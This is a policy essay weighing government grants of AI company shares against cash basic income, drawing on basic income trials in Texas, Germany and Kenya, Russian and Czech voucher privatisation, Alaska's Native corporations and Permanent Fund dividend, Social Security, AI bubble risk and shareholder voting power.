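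Buying new shares makes it cheaper for AI companies to raise money, while taking shares as a tax makes investors worry that the government will do it again. This gives people who want faster AI development a reason to prefer purchases, and people who think the companies are already building too fast a reason to prefer the tax.

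## What people do with capital and with regular payments

Shares that people can sell immediately are worth the same as cash, so the choice between them depends largely on what people do with each. Researchers have tested regular cash payments in careful trials, including one that Altman helped to fund before he became less enthusiastic about the idea. Nobody has run a comparable trial with shares, so the best evidence comes from countries where the government gave them to the whole population.

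### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

Altman backed the American trial because he thought people might need a basic income as AI replaced them at work, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The trial paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40, and their household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment added roughly 40%.

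In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) combined surveys with official employment records and time diaries that participants kept on their phones. In the January 2026 revision, recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients were also 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labor market, and their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower.

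For each extra dollar a household received, its other income fell by 28 cents. Recipients' payments were $11,400 a year higher than the control group's, so a typical recipient's household earned about $3,200 less and ended up about $8,200 better off. At the end of the program, 72% of recipients had a job, compared with 74% of the control group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*.

Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Those who were out of work took an average of 0.8 months longer to find a job than the control group, whose average was 7.8 months, but the jobs they found were no better. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out an hourly wage gain of more than 58 cents. This is evidence against the argument that a basic income lets people hold out for better work, but it isn't decisive, because employers had no reason to improve their offers when hardly any applicants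 had the payment.

Recipients spent nearly all the money as it came in, mainly on everyday goods and services. They became more interested in starting a business but weren't noticeably more likely to start one. They felt better in the first year, but then the difference disappeared. So monthly payments totaling $36,000 made people's lives more comfortable for three years but left most of them without much wealth. Bridgewater could fairly cite this as a reason to give people assets. But the recipients had low incomes, and for many of them paying the bills was probably the best use of the money.

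### €1,200 a month in Germany

About two million people volunteered for the German trial, which a charity funded with private donations. The trial paid participants €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* reports that 122 people received the payments and that the researchers compared 107 of them with a control group of 1,580. All of them were between 21 and 40, lived alone when the trial began and had low to middle incomes.

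Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, found no effect on employment. About 3% of recipients switched to part-time work, and about 3% more of them enrolled in training or education. The government lost roughly €90 per recipient each month in taxes and social insurance contributions, or 7.5% of the payment, although the true loss could be zero. A 2026 version of the paper reports the same results.

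The German and American results are closer than people often suggest when they say that the Germans kept working and the Americans worked less. The German recipients reported working 1.3 hours a week less, which is in the middle of the American range. The German trial had only 107 recipients, so its results rule out a change in employment of more than 5 points, but not a drop the size of the American one.

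The two trials differ more on saving and happiness. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the German recipients saved a third of the money, or about €14,400 over three years, and gave 7% to 8% of it to other people and charities. Their satisfaction with life rose by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about two-thirds of the way up. Eighteen months after the payments stopped, their score on an index combining mental health and wellbeing was still well above the control group's.

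Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the Americans benefited less because they shared the money with households of about three people. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and more generous benefits than the United States. The savings may also be part of the explanation, since recipients probably still had some of the money at the last survey. At least for single people whose basic needs are secure, regular cash can become capital without a rule requiring them to save.

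### Why a small trial can't predict a national payment

A thousand recipients spread across 19 counties in two states are too few to change wages or rents, but payments to everyone could. When one waiter in Dallas uses a monthly payment to drop a shift, another takes it at the same pay. But if every waiter got $1,000 a month and wanted fewer shifts, restaurants would have to raise wages, charge more or close earlier. Higher wages would then bring some waiters back. Similarly, a landlord won't raise the rent for a whole building because one tenant gets a payment, but might if all of them do.

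Donors also provided most of the money in these trials, and neither control group had to fund the payments. A national payment needs taxes, which could discourage work or raise prices.

The payments were temporary as well. If someone invested the full $36,000 from the American trial at 3% after inflation, they would get only $90 a month for life. A person who planned that far ahead would hardly change how much they worked. Recipients mostly spent the money as it arrived, but they knew they would need a paycheck afterward. A payment for life might lead some people to retire early or never train for a demanding job, and give others the confidence to try something that takes ten years to succeed.

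Alaska provides the best evidence of the wider effects because nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend from a state fund since 1982. There is no control group within the state, so *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a weighted average of other states that resembled it before the payments began. Employment was no lower in Alaska, but the share of Alaskans working part time was 1.8 percentage points higher, an increase of 17%.

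Studies of lottery winners imply that Alaska's dividend should have cut employment by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans also spend the dividend, and research on other kinds of spending implies that this should have raised employment by about 1 point. A small trial would detect only the first effect. Jones and Marinescu found signs of both. People seemed to work less in industries that sell outside the state, but not in those that depend on local customers.

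Even in 2015, a good year, Alaska's dividend was only $2,072, about a sixth of what the American trial paid in a year, so we can't learn much from it about a basic income that someone could live on. It is a good guide to the cash that Bridgewater's token tax could fund, about $2,200 a year per adult on the generous reading, and it suggests that such a payment wouldn't noticeably reduce employment. But Alaska's money comes from oil and investments, while the token tax would take money from businesses and consumers who would have spent some of it, so a payment funded by the tax would do less to create jobs.

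### Lump sums and monthly payments in Kenya

The Kenyan trial comes closest to comparing capital with income, because it gave adults in some villages one large payment and adults in others a series of small ones. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, randomly assigned 295 poor rural villages to four groups. In 100 villages nobody received anything. In the rest, the charity GiveDirectly paid about 23,000 adults individually through their phones, so a woman who left her husband would keep her payments.

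The researchers surveyed people after about two years, when adults in all three groups had each received about $500 but only one group expected more money.

| | Lump sum | Two years of payments | Twelve years of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages | 71 | 80 | 44 |
| Payment per adult | About $500, in two parts | About $23 a month | About $23 a month |
| Business activity | Largest rise | Smallest rise | Nearly as large as with the lump sum |
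| Household income | Up by about half | Up | No clear change |
| Total hours of work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Consumption | Up | Up | Up by about 5%, possibly by chance |
| Depression | Fell, by about half as much as with twelve years of payments | Fell | Fell |

In the villages with twelve years of payments, the number of businesses outside farming rose by 25% and their net revenue nearly doubled. Most of the growth was in small shops. The lump sum had somewhat larger effects, but the difference could be due to chance. The lump-sum villages had more businesses than the villages with two years of payments, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

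Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a business pays well only after a large initial investment. Suppose a market stall costs $300. Someone with a lump sum can open it immediately, while someone who saves $15 of each monthly payment needs 20 months. If the payments stop after two years, only four payments are left to buy stock, so saving for the stall may not seem worth the sacrifice. If they last twelve years, more than ten years of payments remain.

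People who received monthly payments often tried to turn them into lump sums by joining savings clubs, in which members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot. Those with twelve years of payments put far more into these clubs than the others. In an earlier GiveDirectly program, households that could choose between a lump sum and small payments of equal value overwhelmingly took the lump sum.

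Villagers in the trial worked fewer hours for wages, mainly on farms, and more for themselves, so the trial doesn't support the idea that free money makes people idle. Employers had to pay more, and new people moved into some of the villages. There was no sign of more drinking. Households also kept part of the money as wealth, and their assets other than land grew by between a fifth and two-fifths of what they had received.

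Whole villages received the money, so these results include some of the effects on wages and prices that the American and German trials could not measure. The researchers found no clear rise in consumer prices, but their estimate is imprecise. A separate study of lump sums in the same region found inflation of only 0.1%, even though the payments amounted to 15% of the local economy.

Andrew Zeitlin, a Georgetown University economist who wasn't involved in the experiment, called the result impressive, according to OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023). The lump sum did at least as well for business as a promise of future payments that will cost about four times as much, even after discounting those payments at 8% a year. But it did less for people's peace of mind. Someone who has put all the money into a shop has no further payments to rely on if the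 shop fails.

Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, found that basic income recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses when Covid arrived. They were still somewhat less likely to be hungry, ill or depressed than people in villages that had received nothing.

### What carries over to a rich country

Much of the business growth seen in Kenya probably doesn't carry over to the United States. Only 13% of the Kenyan households had a bank account, and the average household borrowed less than it consumed in a month, so someone with a good idea for a shop could be unable to get the few hundred dollars needed to open it. Fewer Americans are in that position, and most Americans work for an employer. In the American trial, $1,000 a month produced no clear increase in new businesses.

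The lump sum was also very large by local standards, at about 14 months of a typical household's income. For an American household, that would be roughly $100,000, which is comparable to Ackerman and Alstott's $80,000 stake. A year of Bridgewater's grants would give a couple about $4,400, less than three weeks of a typical household's income. Vivalt and colleagues describe the nearest American evidence, a trial in which a single payment of $500 or $2,000 slightly reduced people's earnings and had no effect on employment.

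People could also spend the Kenyan lump sum immediately. A villager with $500 of shares that she couldn't sell for five years would not have been able to open a shop. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving people capital they can use right away, but it provides no evidence for giving them locked shares.

Villagers who expected another ten years of payments behaved differently from those whose payments were about to end, even though both groups had received the same amount so far. This finding should apply more widely, so temporary trials may understate how much people would invest under a permanent basic income and how much less they would work.

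### Russia's vouchers

In October 1992 Russia began selling a voucher to every citizen, including babies, for about 5 cents. It had a face value of 10,000 rubles, or about $25, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. People could exchange it for shares in the company they worked for, use it to bid for other companies at auction, put it in an investment fund or sell it for cash.

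A 1994 World Bank volume by officials and advisers who took part in the program gives three reasons for allowing sales: poor people could use the money, a black market would have appeared anyway, and the government wanted ownership to become more concentrated because companies needed some large shareholders to monitor their managers.

Within four months, 95% of Russians had collected their vouchers. In a poll from the last month of the program, only 46% had invested their voucher, while 30% had sold it, 12% had given it away and 12% had done nothing with it, according to The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization*. Most of those who sold had no faith in the program and preferred a few rubles right away.

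Many of the investors chose funds, which collected between a quarter and a third of all vouchers. The funds ended up with only 5.7% of the shares in privatized companies, according to *Voucher Privatization Funds*, because managers and workers could buy shares cheaply before the public auctions. In about three-quarters of companies, they chose an option to buy 51% of the shares at a price based on old book values, while inflation was about 1,000% a year. A survey of about 20 companies found that insiders held roughly 70% of the shares and outside investors about 14%. Managers then bought more shares from their workers.

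Control of Russian companies stayed with a few people only partly because citizens sold their vouchers. Even if nobody had sold, ordinary citizens would have owned a minority of most companies, and managers would have been in charge. The most notorious transfers came later, in 1995, when a few bankers got large stakes in oil and metals companies in return for loans to the government.

By June 1993, auction prices implied that all of Russian industry was worth about $5 billion, or $34 per person. One explanation for the low prices in the World Bank volume is that outsiders expected managers to keep the profits for themselves. Many Russians did not get a fair price when they sold. A person selling a few Anthropic shares would, because American shareholders have much better legal protection and anyone can look up the price of a listed share.

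### Czechoslovakia's investment funds

Czechoslovakia ran its first round of voucher privatization in 1992. Adults could pay 1,000 crowns, a little under a third of the average monthly wage, for a book of 1,000 points to bid for shares in 1,491 companies. According to *Using vouchers to privatize an economy* (Svejnar and Singer, 1994), each book was on paper a claim on assets worth 35,000 crowns, or about 11 months' pay.

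Even so, fewer than a million people had registered by the original deadline. Interest rose sharply only when the Harvard Fund and its competitors promised to buy people's shares back at a fixed minimum price, according to *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds*. Eventually, 8.57 million people took part. Many of them seem to have wanted a guaranteed profit more than they wanted to own a company.

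Unlike Russians, they couldn't sell their vouchers for cash. Control became concentrated anyway, because people placed 72% of their points with funds, and the 13 largest funds received 56% of those. These 13 funds therefore decided how to use about 40% of all the points before anyone had a share to sell.

Letting a professional choose was a sensible way for an inexperienced investor to spread risk, but fund managers could gain more by cheating than by doing their job. A manager whose fee is 2% of a fund's value gets 2 crowns for adding 100 crowns to it, but 100 crowns for secretly moving 100 crowns into his own company. This happened often enough that Czechs gave it a name, tunneling. *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization* (1997), a World Bank note on Russia and the Czech Republic, describes the funds' dividends as extremely low.

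Ownership became more concentrated after the shares began trading. Kočenda and Valachy (2002), in *Firm Ownership Structures*, found that between 1996 and 1999 the stakes of every type of owner except banks grew. Kočenda, in *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance*, reported that the biggest shareholder usually had the decisive say, but that concentration alone didn't explain which companies did well.

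An American index fund is far cheaper and safer than a Czech voucher fund. But most citizens would probably leave their AI shares in a fund, and its managers would then vote those shares. The plan could therefore spread wealth widely while leaving control with a few large institutions.

### Alaska's locked shares

The United States also has experience with shares that people can't freely sell. In 1971 Congress settled Native land claims in Alaska by transferring about 44 million acres and $962.5 million, mostly to new corporations that Alaska Natives would own. The transfer amounted to about 550 acres and $12,000 for each of the roughly 80,000 people who enrolled. They received stock instead of land or money, usually 100 shares in a regional corporation, and many also received shares in a village corporation.

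The law banned share sales for 20 years, mainly to stop outsiders from getting the land by buying the companies. Before the ban ran out, Congress extended it indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. People can leave their shares to heirs or give them to certain relatives.

What owners received depended heavily on their corporation. The economist Steve Colt calculated that the 12 regional corporations based in Alaska lost about $380 million on their business operations in their first two decades, which was most of their starting cash. One of them, Bering Straits, went through bankruptcy in the 1980s. Cook Inlet Region earned so much from telecommunications that in 2000 it paid a special dividend of about $50,000 to anyone with 100 shares. Arctic Slope has oil on its land and has often paid thousands of dollars a year. Congress had expected resources to be uneven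 and required the regional corporations to share 70% of their timber and mineral revenue, but this only partly reduced the differences.

The ban on selling shares meant that a shareholder in a struggling corporation couldn't sell and invest in something better. It also protected bad managers, because no investor could buy up the shares and replace the management. And without a market price, shareholders had trouble judging what their shares were worth. These serious drawbacks affected shareholders whether or not they cared about keeping the land.

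The ban achieved its main purpose. More than half a century later, the corporations still belong to Alaska Natives and their heirs. But the ban didn't keep ownership equal. The law gave shares only to people alive on the day it passed, so younger people had to inherit them, receive them as a gift or wait for their corporation to vote to include them. Some corporations did, which left existing owners with a smaller fraction of the company.

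Many Alaska Natives also receive the state dividend. It comes from one diversified fund and pays the same amount to everyone who qualifies, while the dividend from their Native corporation depends on where their family enrolled and how well the corporation's managers did. The state dividend is better for someone who mainly needs a dependable income. Owning the corporation matters more to people who want to keep their land and have a say in how the company uses it.

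### Letting people sell

If Americans sold their AI shares at the rate Russians sold their vouchers, they would immediately sell about $180 billion of every $600 billion in shares the government bought, mostly to people with spare money. The comparison is rough because many Russians sold because of distrust, but Americans who are behind on rent would have an even better reason to sell.

If the government handed out shares every year, selling would do less lasting damage under Bridgewater's plan than it did in Russia, where people who sold had nothing left. Americans who sold one year's shares would receive more the next. Those who sold every year would have a small basic income, while those who could afford to wait would build up wealth, so a plan meant to reduce inequality could widen the gap between the two groups. But that isn't a good reason to stop poor families from selling, because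 a ban would leave them with the same low income and shares they couldn't use.

The government could compromise by letting people sell half of each grant. On a yearly grant of $2,222, that would give them about $93 a month in cash, and their holdings would grow half as fast. It could instead allow sales only after a job loss, but then officials would have to check who had lost a job.

Another possibility is to let people sell their shares only to a public fund, at the market price. That would give them money in an emergency and stop rich investors from buying up the shares. But the fund would need a lot of cash in a recession, when many people would want to sell at once. Over time, ownership would also move from individual citizens to the state, and Bridgewater's plan would become more like Sanders's.

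A permanent ban on selling shares prevents ownership from becoming concentrated, but it removes most of what makes ownership attractive. A person who can never sell, can't choose another company and has too few votes to influence decisions has little more than an income that rises and falls with profits. A diversified public fund that pays everyone a dividend would serve the same purpose more simply.

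### Claims that nobody has tested

The voucher programs offer little support for Jensen's argument that owners participate more in the economy. Fewer than half of Russians invested their vouchers, and most Czechoslovaks let a fund make the decisions. Americans might well behave differently, because both countries were poor, had no working stock market and were going through a collapse in output. Many Americans already hold index funds through their retirement accounts and leave the money alone for decades, which suggests that they are more likely to hold their shares patiently than to become active owners.

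Supporters of a basic income have good evidence from trials that most people keep working when they receive cash. But in all of these trials there was work for people to go back to. None of them tested what happens to people's mental health, skills or sense of purpose when they receive payments for years and no employer wants to hire them. The trials also don't show whether workers with a basic income could bargain for a larger share of what AI produces.

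A trial comparing shares directly with cash would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give 1,000 adults $2,222 a year in cash, another 1,000 the same amount in an index fund they could sell, and another 1,000 the same fund with a five-year lock. Over three years the grants would cost about $20 million, roughly half of what the American trial paid out. The results would show how many people sell, what they need the money for, and whether those who keep their shares are any better off when they lose a job. The trial wouldn't measure the effect of large government purchases on share prices.

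## Political risk and market risk for the recipients

A three-year trial wouldn't show how people fare when the stock market crashes or a new majority takes over Congress. Anyone who gets shares or cash from the government for decades will probably live through both. Jensen thinks shares leave politicians less control than cash payments do. He is right about shares that people already own, but most of what people would get under his plan would still depend on future votes, and shares carry a market risk that cash doesn't.

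### Where politicians could interfere

Congress could change Bridgewater's plan at five points. Changes at two of them, the token tax and the eligibility rules, would have much the same effect on a UBI funded by that tax, but changes at the other three would affect only the shares.

| What Congress could change | Shares people already own | Shares they expect later | A UBI from the same tax |
|---|---|---|---|
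| The token tax | Little direct effect | Fewer or none | Smaller or none |
| The list of companies | Price may fall if the government stops buying | Different companies | No effect |
| Who qualifies | No effect | Some people get nothing | Some people get nothing |
| Taxes on dividends and gains | Less income after tax | Less income after tax | No effect, but Congress could tax the payment |
| The right to sell | Harder to use | Harder to use | No effect |

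Together, the later grants are worth much more than the first few. The 25-year-old who gets $2,222 of shares every year would have about $268,000 at 65. If Congress repealed the token tax after four years, she would keep the shares she had already received, but they would grow to only about $55,000 by age 65. She would lose the other 36 grants, just as she would if they were paid in cash.

Choosing which companies to include would give politicians a power they don't have under a UBI. If the government spent $150 billion a year on shares in a dozen companies, it would buy an average of $12.5 billion in each. A president could threaten to drop a company from the list, or a senator could insist on adding a weak one from their state, leaving citizens with its shares. A voluntary plan would leave the choice largely to the companies. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026)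 reports industry estimates that companies might donate between 1% and 5% of their stock. If the companies were together worth $15 trillion, that would be $556 to $2,778 per adult.

Congress could take back some of the income from shares by raising taxes on it, without taking away the shares. If the 25-year-old eventually draws $10,700 a year and the tax on it rises by 20 percentage points, she loses $2,140 a year. Rich shareholders would normally face the same tax increase, which would give her powerful allies that people on a basic income don't have.

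Owning the shares could also disqualify poorer people from existing benefits. Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, generally excludes single people with more than $2,000 in savings and investments. One grant of $2,222 in shares could therefore cost a disabled person up to $994 a month. To prevent this, Congress would have to exempt the shares, and a later Congress could remove the exemption.

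Outright confiscation is much less likely, since the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. But a government can make people give up their property without formally seizing it. In 2010 Hungary told about three million members of compulsory private pension funds that if they stayed, they would stop building up a state pension. Nearly all handed their savings to the state. Shares in an ordinary brokerage account would be safer than shares in a special account that the government designed and can attach conditions to.

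### Alaska's Permanent Fund

The best evidence on dividends that politicians control comes from Alaska. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar revenue, mostly from oil, into a Permanent Fund. The state may only invest the fund's principal, so spending it would take another amendment. Justice Winfree (2017), in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, explains that the amendment's supporters wanted to save for the future and prevent wasteful spending of the large oil revenues about to arrive.

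The fund is now worth $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026), so in that respect the amendment has worked extremely well.

The dividend came later, through ordinary laws. The first version, in 1980, would have paid adults $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since statehood, but the US Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional. The legislature then approved equal payments, starting with $1,000 in 1982, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*.

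Under the formula set by law, the state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total and sets aside half of that for dividends. If the fund earned $4 billion in each of the five years, the total would be $20 billion, 21% of it would be $4.2 billion, and $2.1 billion would go to dividends, or $3,500 each for 600,000 people.

For more than three decades the legislature funded the dividend according to the formula. It did so again in 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, approving an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half, leaving $695.65 million, and each recipient got $1,022. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the veto his most difficult decision as governor but said it was necessary to ensure future dividends.

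A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends automatically, so the governor had nothing to veto. The state supreme court disagreed. Winfree wrote that the amendment protects money going into the fund, but the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding" with everything else the state pays for.

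### The yearly fight over the dividend

Alaska's dividend has competed badly with schools and other state spending, which now depend on the same money. Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5% of the Alaska Permanent Fund's value each year for dividends and other spending, according to *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (Stone, 2025). The fund's latest transfer was $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue the state can spend freely.

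In his budget for 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed following the formula, which would have paid about $3,650 per person, cost $2.4 billion and drained more than half of the state's budget reserve. KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reports that a House committee backed a similar amount, but the full House cut it to $1,500. The House minority leader predicted that it would "just go down from there," and the Senate cut it to $1,000. Negotiators from the two chambers kept the $1,000 and added a $200 energy payment because war in Iran had pushed up oil prices, according to Sabbatini's *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*.

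Alaska began sending $1,200 each to nearly 600,000 people on October 1, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). That is a third of what the formula would have paid.

The amount is also hard to predict. It was $992 in 2020, $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,702 in 2024, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Recipients got 60% less in 2023 than in 2022. The Juneau Empire reports that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years. The 2022 and 2024 payments fit that pattern, but the 2020 payment was lower than those in the years before and after. Oil prices were also unusually high in 2022, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

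This is good evidence for Jensen. If Alaskans had owned the fund in individual accounts, a governor couldn't have vetoed half their income from it. Divided equally, the fund comes to about $124,000 per resident, and 5% of that is $6,200 a year. But the state would then have had to find $3.8 billion elsewhere, and Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax. Much of the money withheld from dividends went to public services that Alaskans would otherwise have had to pay for or do without.

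Poor families still fared badly. The gap between the formula and the 2026 payment is $2,450 per person, or $9,800 for a family of four. That is about a third of a $30,000 annual income but about 3% of a $300,000 one. An income tax that raised the same amount would have taken much less from the poorer family.

Still, Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982, through oil crashes and under governors of both parties. A payment to nearly everyone seems hard to abolish but fairly easy to shrink. Congress could shrink payments from Sanders's fund as well as a UBI, since it would have to approve both.

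### Why Social Security has done better

Politicians don't always cut regular payments this way. Social Security has paid monthly pensions since 1940, and benefits have risen automatically with prices since 1975. The main difference from Alaska is that Social Security checks keep going out unless Congress passes a law to cut them, while Alaska's dividend is paid only if legislators vote for it each year.

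Paying into Social Security doesn't give retirees a property right to benefits, though, as the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 in *Flemming v. Nestor*. In 1983, with the program a few months from running short of cash, Congress voted to raise the full retirement age gradually from 65 to 67. Someone who retires at 65 under the new rule gets about 13% less each month than under the old one. Congress gave people decades of warning about the change, which people who live on Alaska's dividend never get before a cut.

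Retirees' Social Security benefits have been safe when Congress does nothing, but soon they won't be. Fortune reported in June 2026, citing a budget watchdog, that benefits face a 24% cut in 2032 if Congress doesn't act, because by law the program can pay only what its trust funds and current taxes cover. Someone receiving $2,000 a month would lose $480 of it. Congress has never let this happen, and 2032 will be a good test of whether it will keep protecting benefits.

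A UBI could copy Social Security's automatic payments and yearly increases. It might not inspire the same loyalty, because people feel they earned Social Security by working. But if a token tax funded the UBI, automatic payments would protect people only while the revenue lasted.

Social Security also protects people from falls in the stock market. American share prices fell by more than half between October 2007 and March 2009, but benefits rose by 5.8% in January 2009.

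### The warnings of a bubble

Ray Dalio, who founded Bridgewater but no longer runs it, thinks AI shares are in a bubble. On a podcast in August 2026, he agreed with the investor Jeremy Grantham that this is the biggest investment bubble in American history (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*). In September he said AI would raise productivity enormously and also produce a bubble with "devastating effects on many people" (Pringle, 2026, *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*). Both can be true, because investors can overpay for a technology that later changes the world.

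Dalio's point about wealth and money matters to someone who has just lost a job, because people can't spend shares and have to sell them first. If many need cash at once, the price collapses. In his example, someone borrows against a $100 stake in an AI company, and the stake then falls to $25 while the debt stays the same. If Bridgewater's plan let people borrow against their shares, some would end up poorer than if they had never received any. A ban on such borrowing would be easier to defend than a ban on selling.

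Other investors are less worried. Conrad DeQuadros of Citi Wealth points out that profit margins are near record highs, whereas they shrank in earlier bubbles. JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon thinks only parts of the AI industry are in a bubble. The new listings offer mixed evidence. SpaceX had traded below its offer price by August, but Anthropic was 46% above its offer price on December 3.

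Warnings like these are also a poor guide to timing. Grantham thinks there was already a huge bubble in 2021. Share prices fell by about 25% in 2022, but they have since risen far above their old peak. Someone who had stayed out of the market because of his warning would have missed most of the AI boom.

Jensen, who helps run Bridgewater, has written that the AI boom has entered a more dangerous phase. He argues in Bridgewater's research that AI companies will keep spending even if their share prices fall, because they think the stakes are too high to stop. If he is right, citizens could own shares in companies that keep spending heavily on data centers after investors have lost faith in the companies.

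Bridgewater's plan could help inflate a bubble. Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management looks for four signs of a bubble, including an influx of new investors and a surge in new shares. The plan would turn about 270 million adults into AI investors and make it much easier for companies to sell new stock.

### How AI shares could disappoint

By October 2002 the Nasdaq index had fallen 77% from its 2000 peak. A $2,222 grant invested at the peak would have shrunk to $511, and the index didn't regain its old level until 2015. Yearly grants would reduce the loss from such a fall, because some shares would be bought at lower prices. Suppose the government makes four grants of equal dollar value, two when a share costs $100 and two after the price halves to $50. The holding would then be worth 25% less than the government paid for it. But an AI crash would probably also reduce spending on AI, so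 the token tax would raise less money just when share prices were low.

Shares can be a poor investment even when the company does well. Cisco, which makes internet equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Investors who bought its shares then were right about the internet but paid far too much. Cisco's annual profit has since nearly quadrupled, but its share price didn't return to its 2000 peak until December 2025.

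The profits could also go to companies whose shares the government didn't buy, or competition could lower prices, so that customers would gain instead. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations over the previous half century. AI companies could keep a much larger share and still earn less than investors expect.

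### AI shares as insurance

AI shares could insure people against losing their jobs to AI, but only if the companies keep the profits.

The table covers a worker who has received four yearly grants, now worth about $9,600, and then loses $20,000 a year in wages. If AI profits soar, AI shares triple and taxable spending on AI doubles. If competition removes the profits, AI shares halve. Taxable spending also halves, because AI prices fall by 80% while use rises to only two and a half times its previous level. The index fund has a quarter of its money in AI companies. Its other companies keep their value if AI stays expensive. If AI becomes cheap, they gain 30% because they keep some of what they save on it.

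| | AI replaces workers and AI profits soar | AI replaces workers but competition removes the profits |
|---|---|---|
| Lost wages | $20,000 a year | $20,000 a year |
| $9,600 in AI shares | $28,800 | $4,800 |
| $9,600 in a broad index fund | $14,400 | $10,560 |
| $2,222 a year in cash from the token tax | $4,444 a year | $1,111 a year |

If profits soar, the worker can sell the AI shares and replace the lost wages for about 17 months, but if competition removes the profits, the shares last less than three months. The worker has lost the same job in both cases, so the shares fail as insurance in one of the two situations they were meant to cover.

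Cash from the token tax isn't reliable either, because it also shrinks when AI gets cheaper. It would probably fall somewhat less than the value of shares, since the tax depends on AI companies' sales and share prices depend on their profits. A company with sales of $100 and costs of $70 makes a profit of $30. If it cuts prices by 20% and sells no more than before, its sales fall by a fifth, to $80, but its profit falls by two-thirds, to $10.

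Bridgewater's plan exposes people to both risks. The value of the shares they own depends on AI profits, and the size of each new grant depends on the token tax. In a bad case, their savings and their next grant both halve. Someone who receives cash instead loses only part of the next payment, but has probably spent the earlier ones and has no savings to fall back on.

The government could steady the cash payments by averaging the revenue over five years. If revenue halved after four good years, the payment would fall by only 10% in the first year. Alaska's formula worked like this in 2001. The fund had just lost money for the first time in its history, but the dividend fell by less than 10%, to $1,850, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Dividend Dips but Continues to Roll In*. Averaging only delays the full drop, though. If revenue stayed at half its earlier level, the payment would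 also halve by the fifth year.

A broad index fund pays out less than AI shares in the best case but loses much less in the bad one, because it also owns companies that use AI. *How to share the AI windfall* makes a similar point in favor of taxing profits, since a government that taxes companies doesn't have to guess which of them will benefit most. A broad fund still fails if competition passes all the gains to customers. Cheaper goods would then help everyone a little, but they wouldn't make up for a lost salary or lower rents much.

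AI shares may also be an expensive way to insure against losing a job to AI. Investors already know that these companies could make large profits by replacing workers, so the share price reflects that possibility. If many people buy the shares as insurance, they will push the price up further. The broad fund seems better for someone with few savings. Someone with a secure pension and a job that AI threatens could reasonably take more risk on AI shares.

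### What a few votes are worth

Shares give people votes as well as money, and Bridgewater worries about a few companies having too much power over AI. If citizens together owned 4% of an AI company, they could affect a close contest, but only if they voted and agreed. Individual investors typically vote about 30% of their shares. If citizens did the same and split 60 to 40, their votes would shift the result by 0.24% of the company's shares. A fund that voted the whole 4% the same way would have about 17 times as much effect.

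A small shareholder can occasionally have a large influence on a company. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil and won three seats on its board by running an expensive campaign and persuading large fund managers to vote with it. A fund with 4% could afford such a campaign, but a citizen with $2,222 of stock could not.

Neither would achieve much against a founder who controls most of the votes. The credit rating agency Moody's has flagged Musk's concentrated voting power at SpaceX as a risk, according to Lichtenberg. Sanders's 50% stake would be large enough to matter even at SpaceX, but it would also give a lot of power to whoever ran the fund. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, warns that if the government owned and controlled AI companies, it could make benefits conditional on approved behavior. His warning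 is speculative and concerns control more than ownership, but it is a reason to keep the fund's managers separate from the officials who decide who gets paid.

Citizens could also own the shares individually and pool the votes. Each person could name an organization to vote on their behalf, such as a union, a consumer group or an AI safety organization, and switch to another at any time. A group that ten million people chose would control about 0.15% of each company, which is more than Engine No. 1 had, but it would still need to win over the large fund managers.
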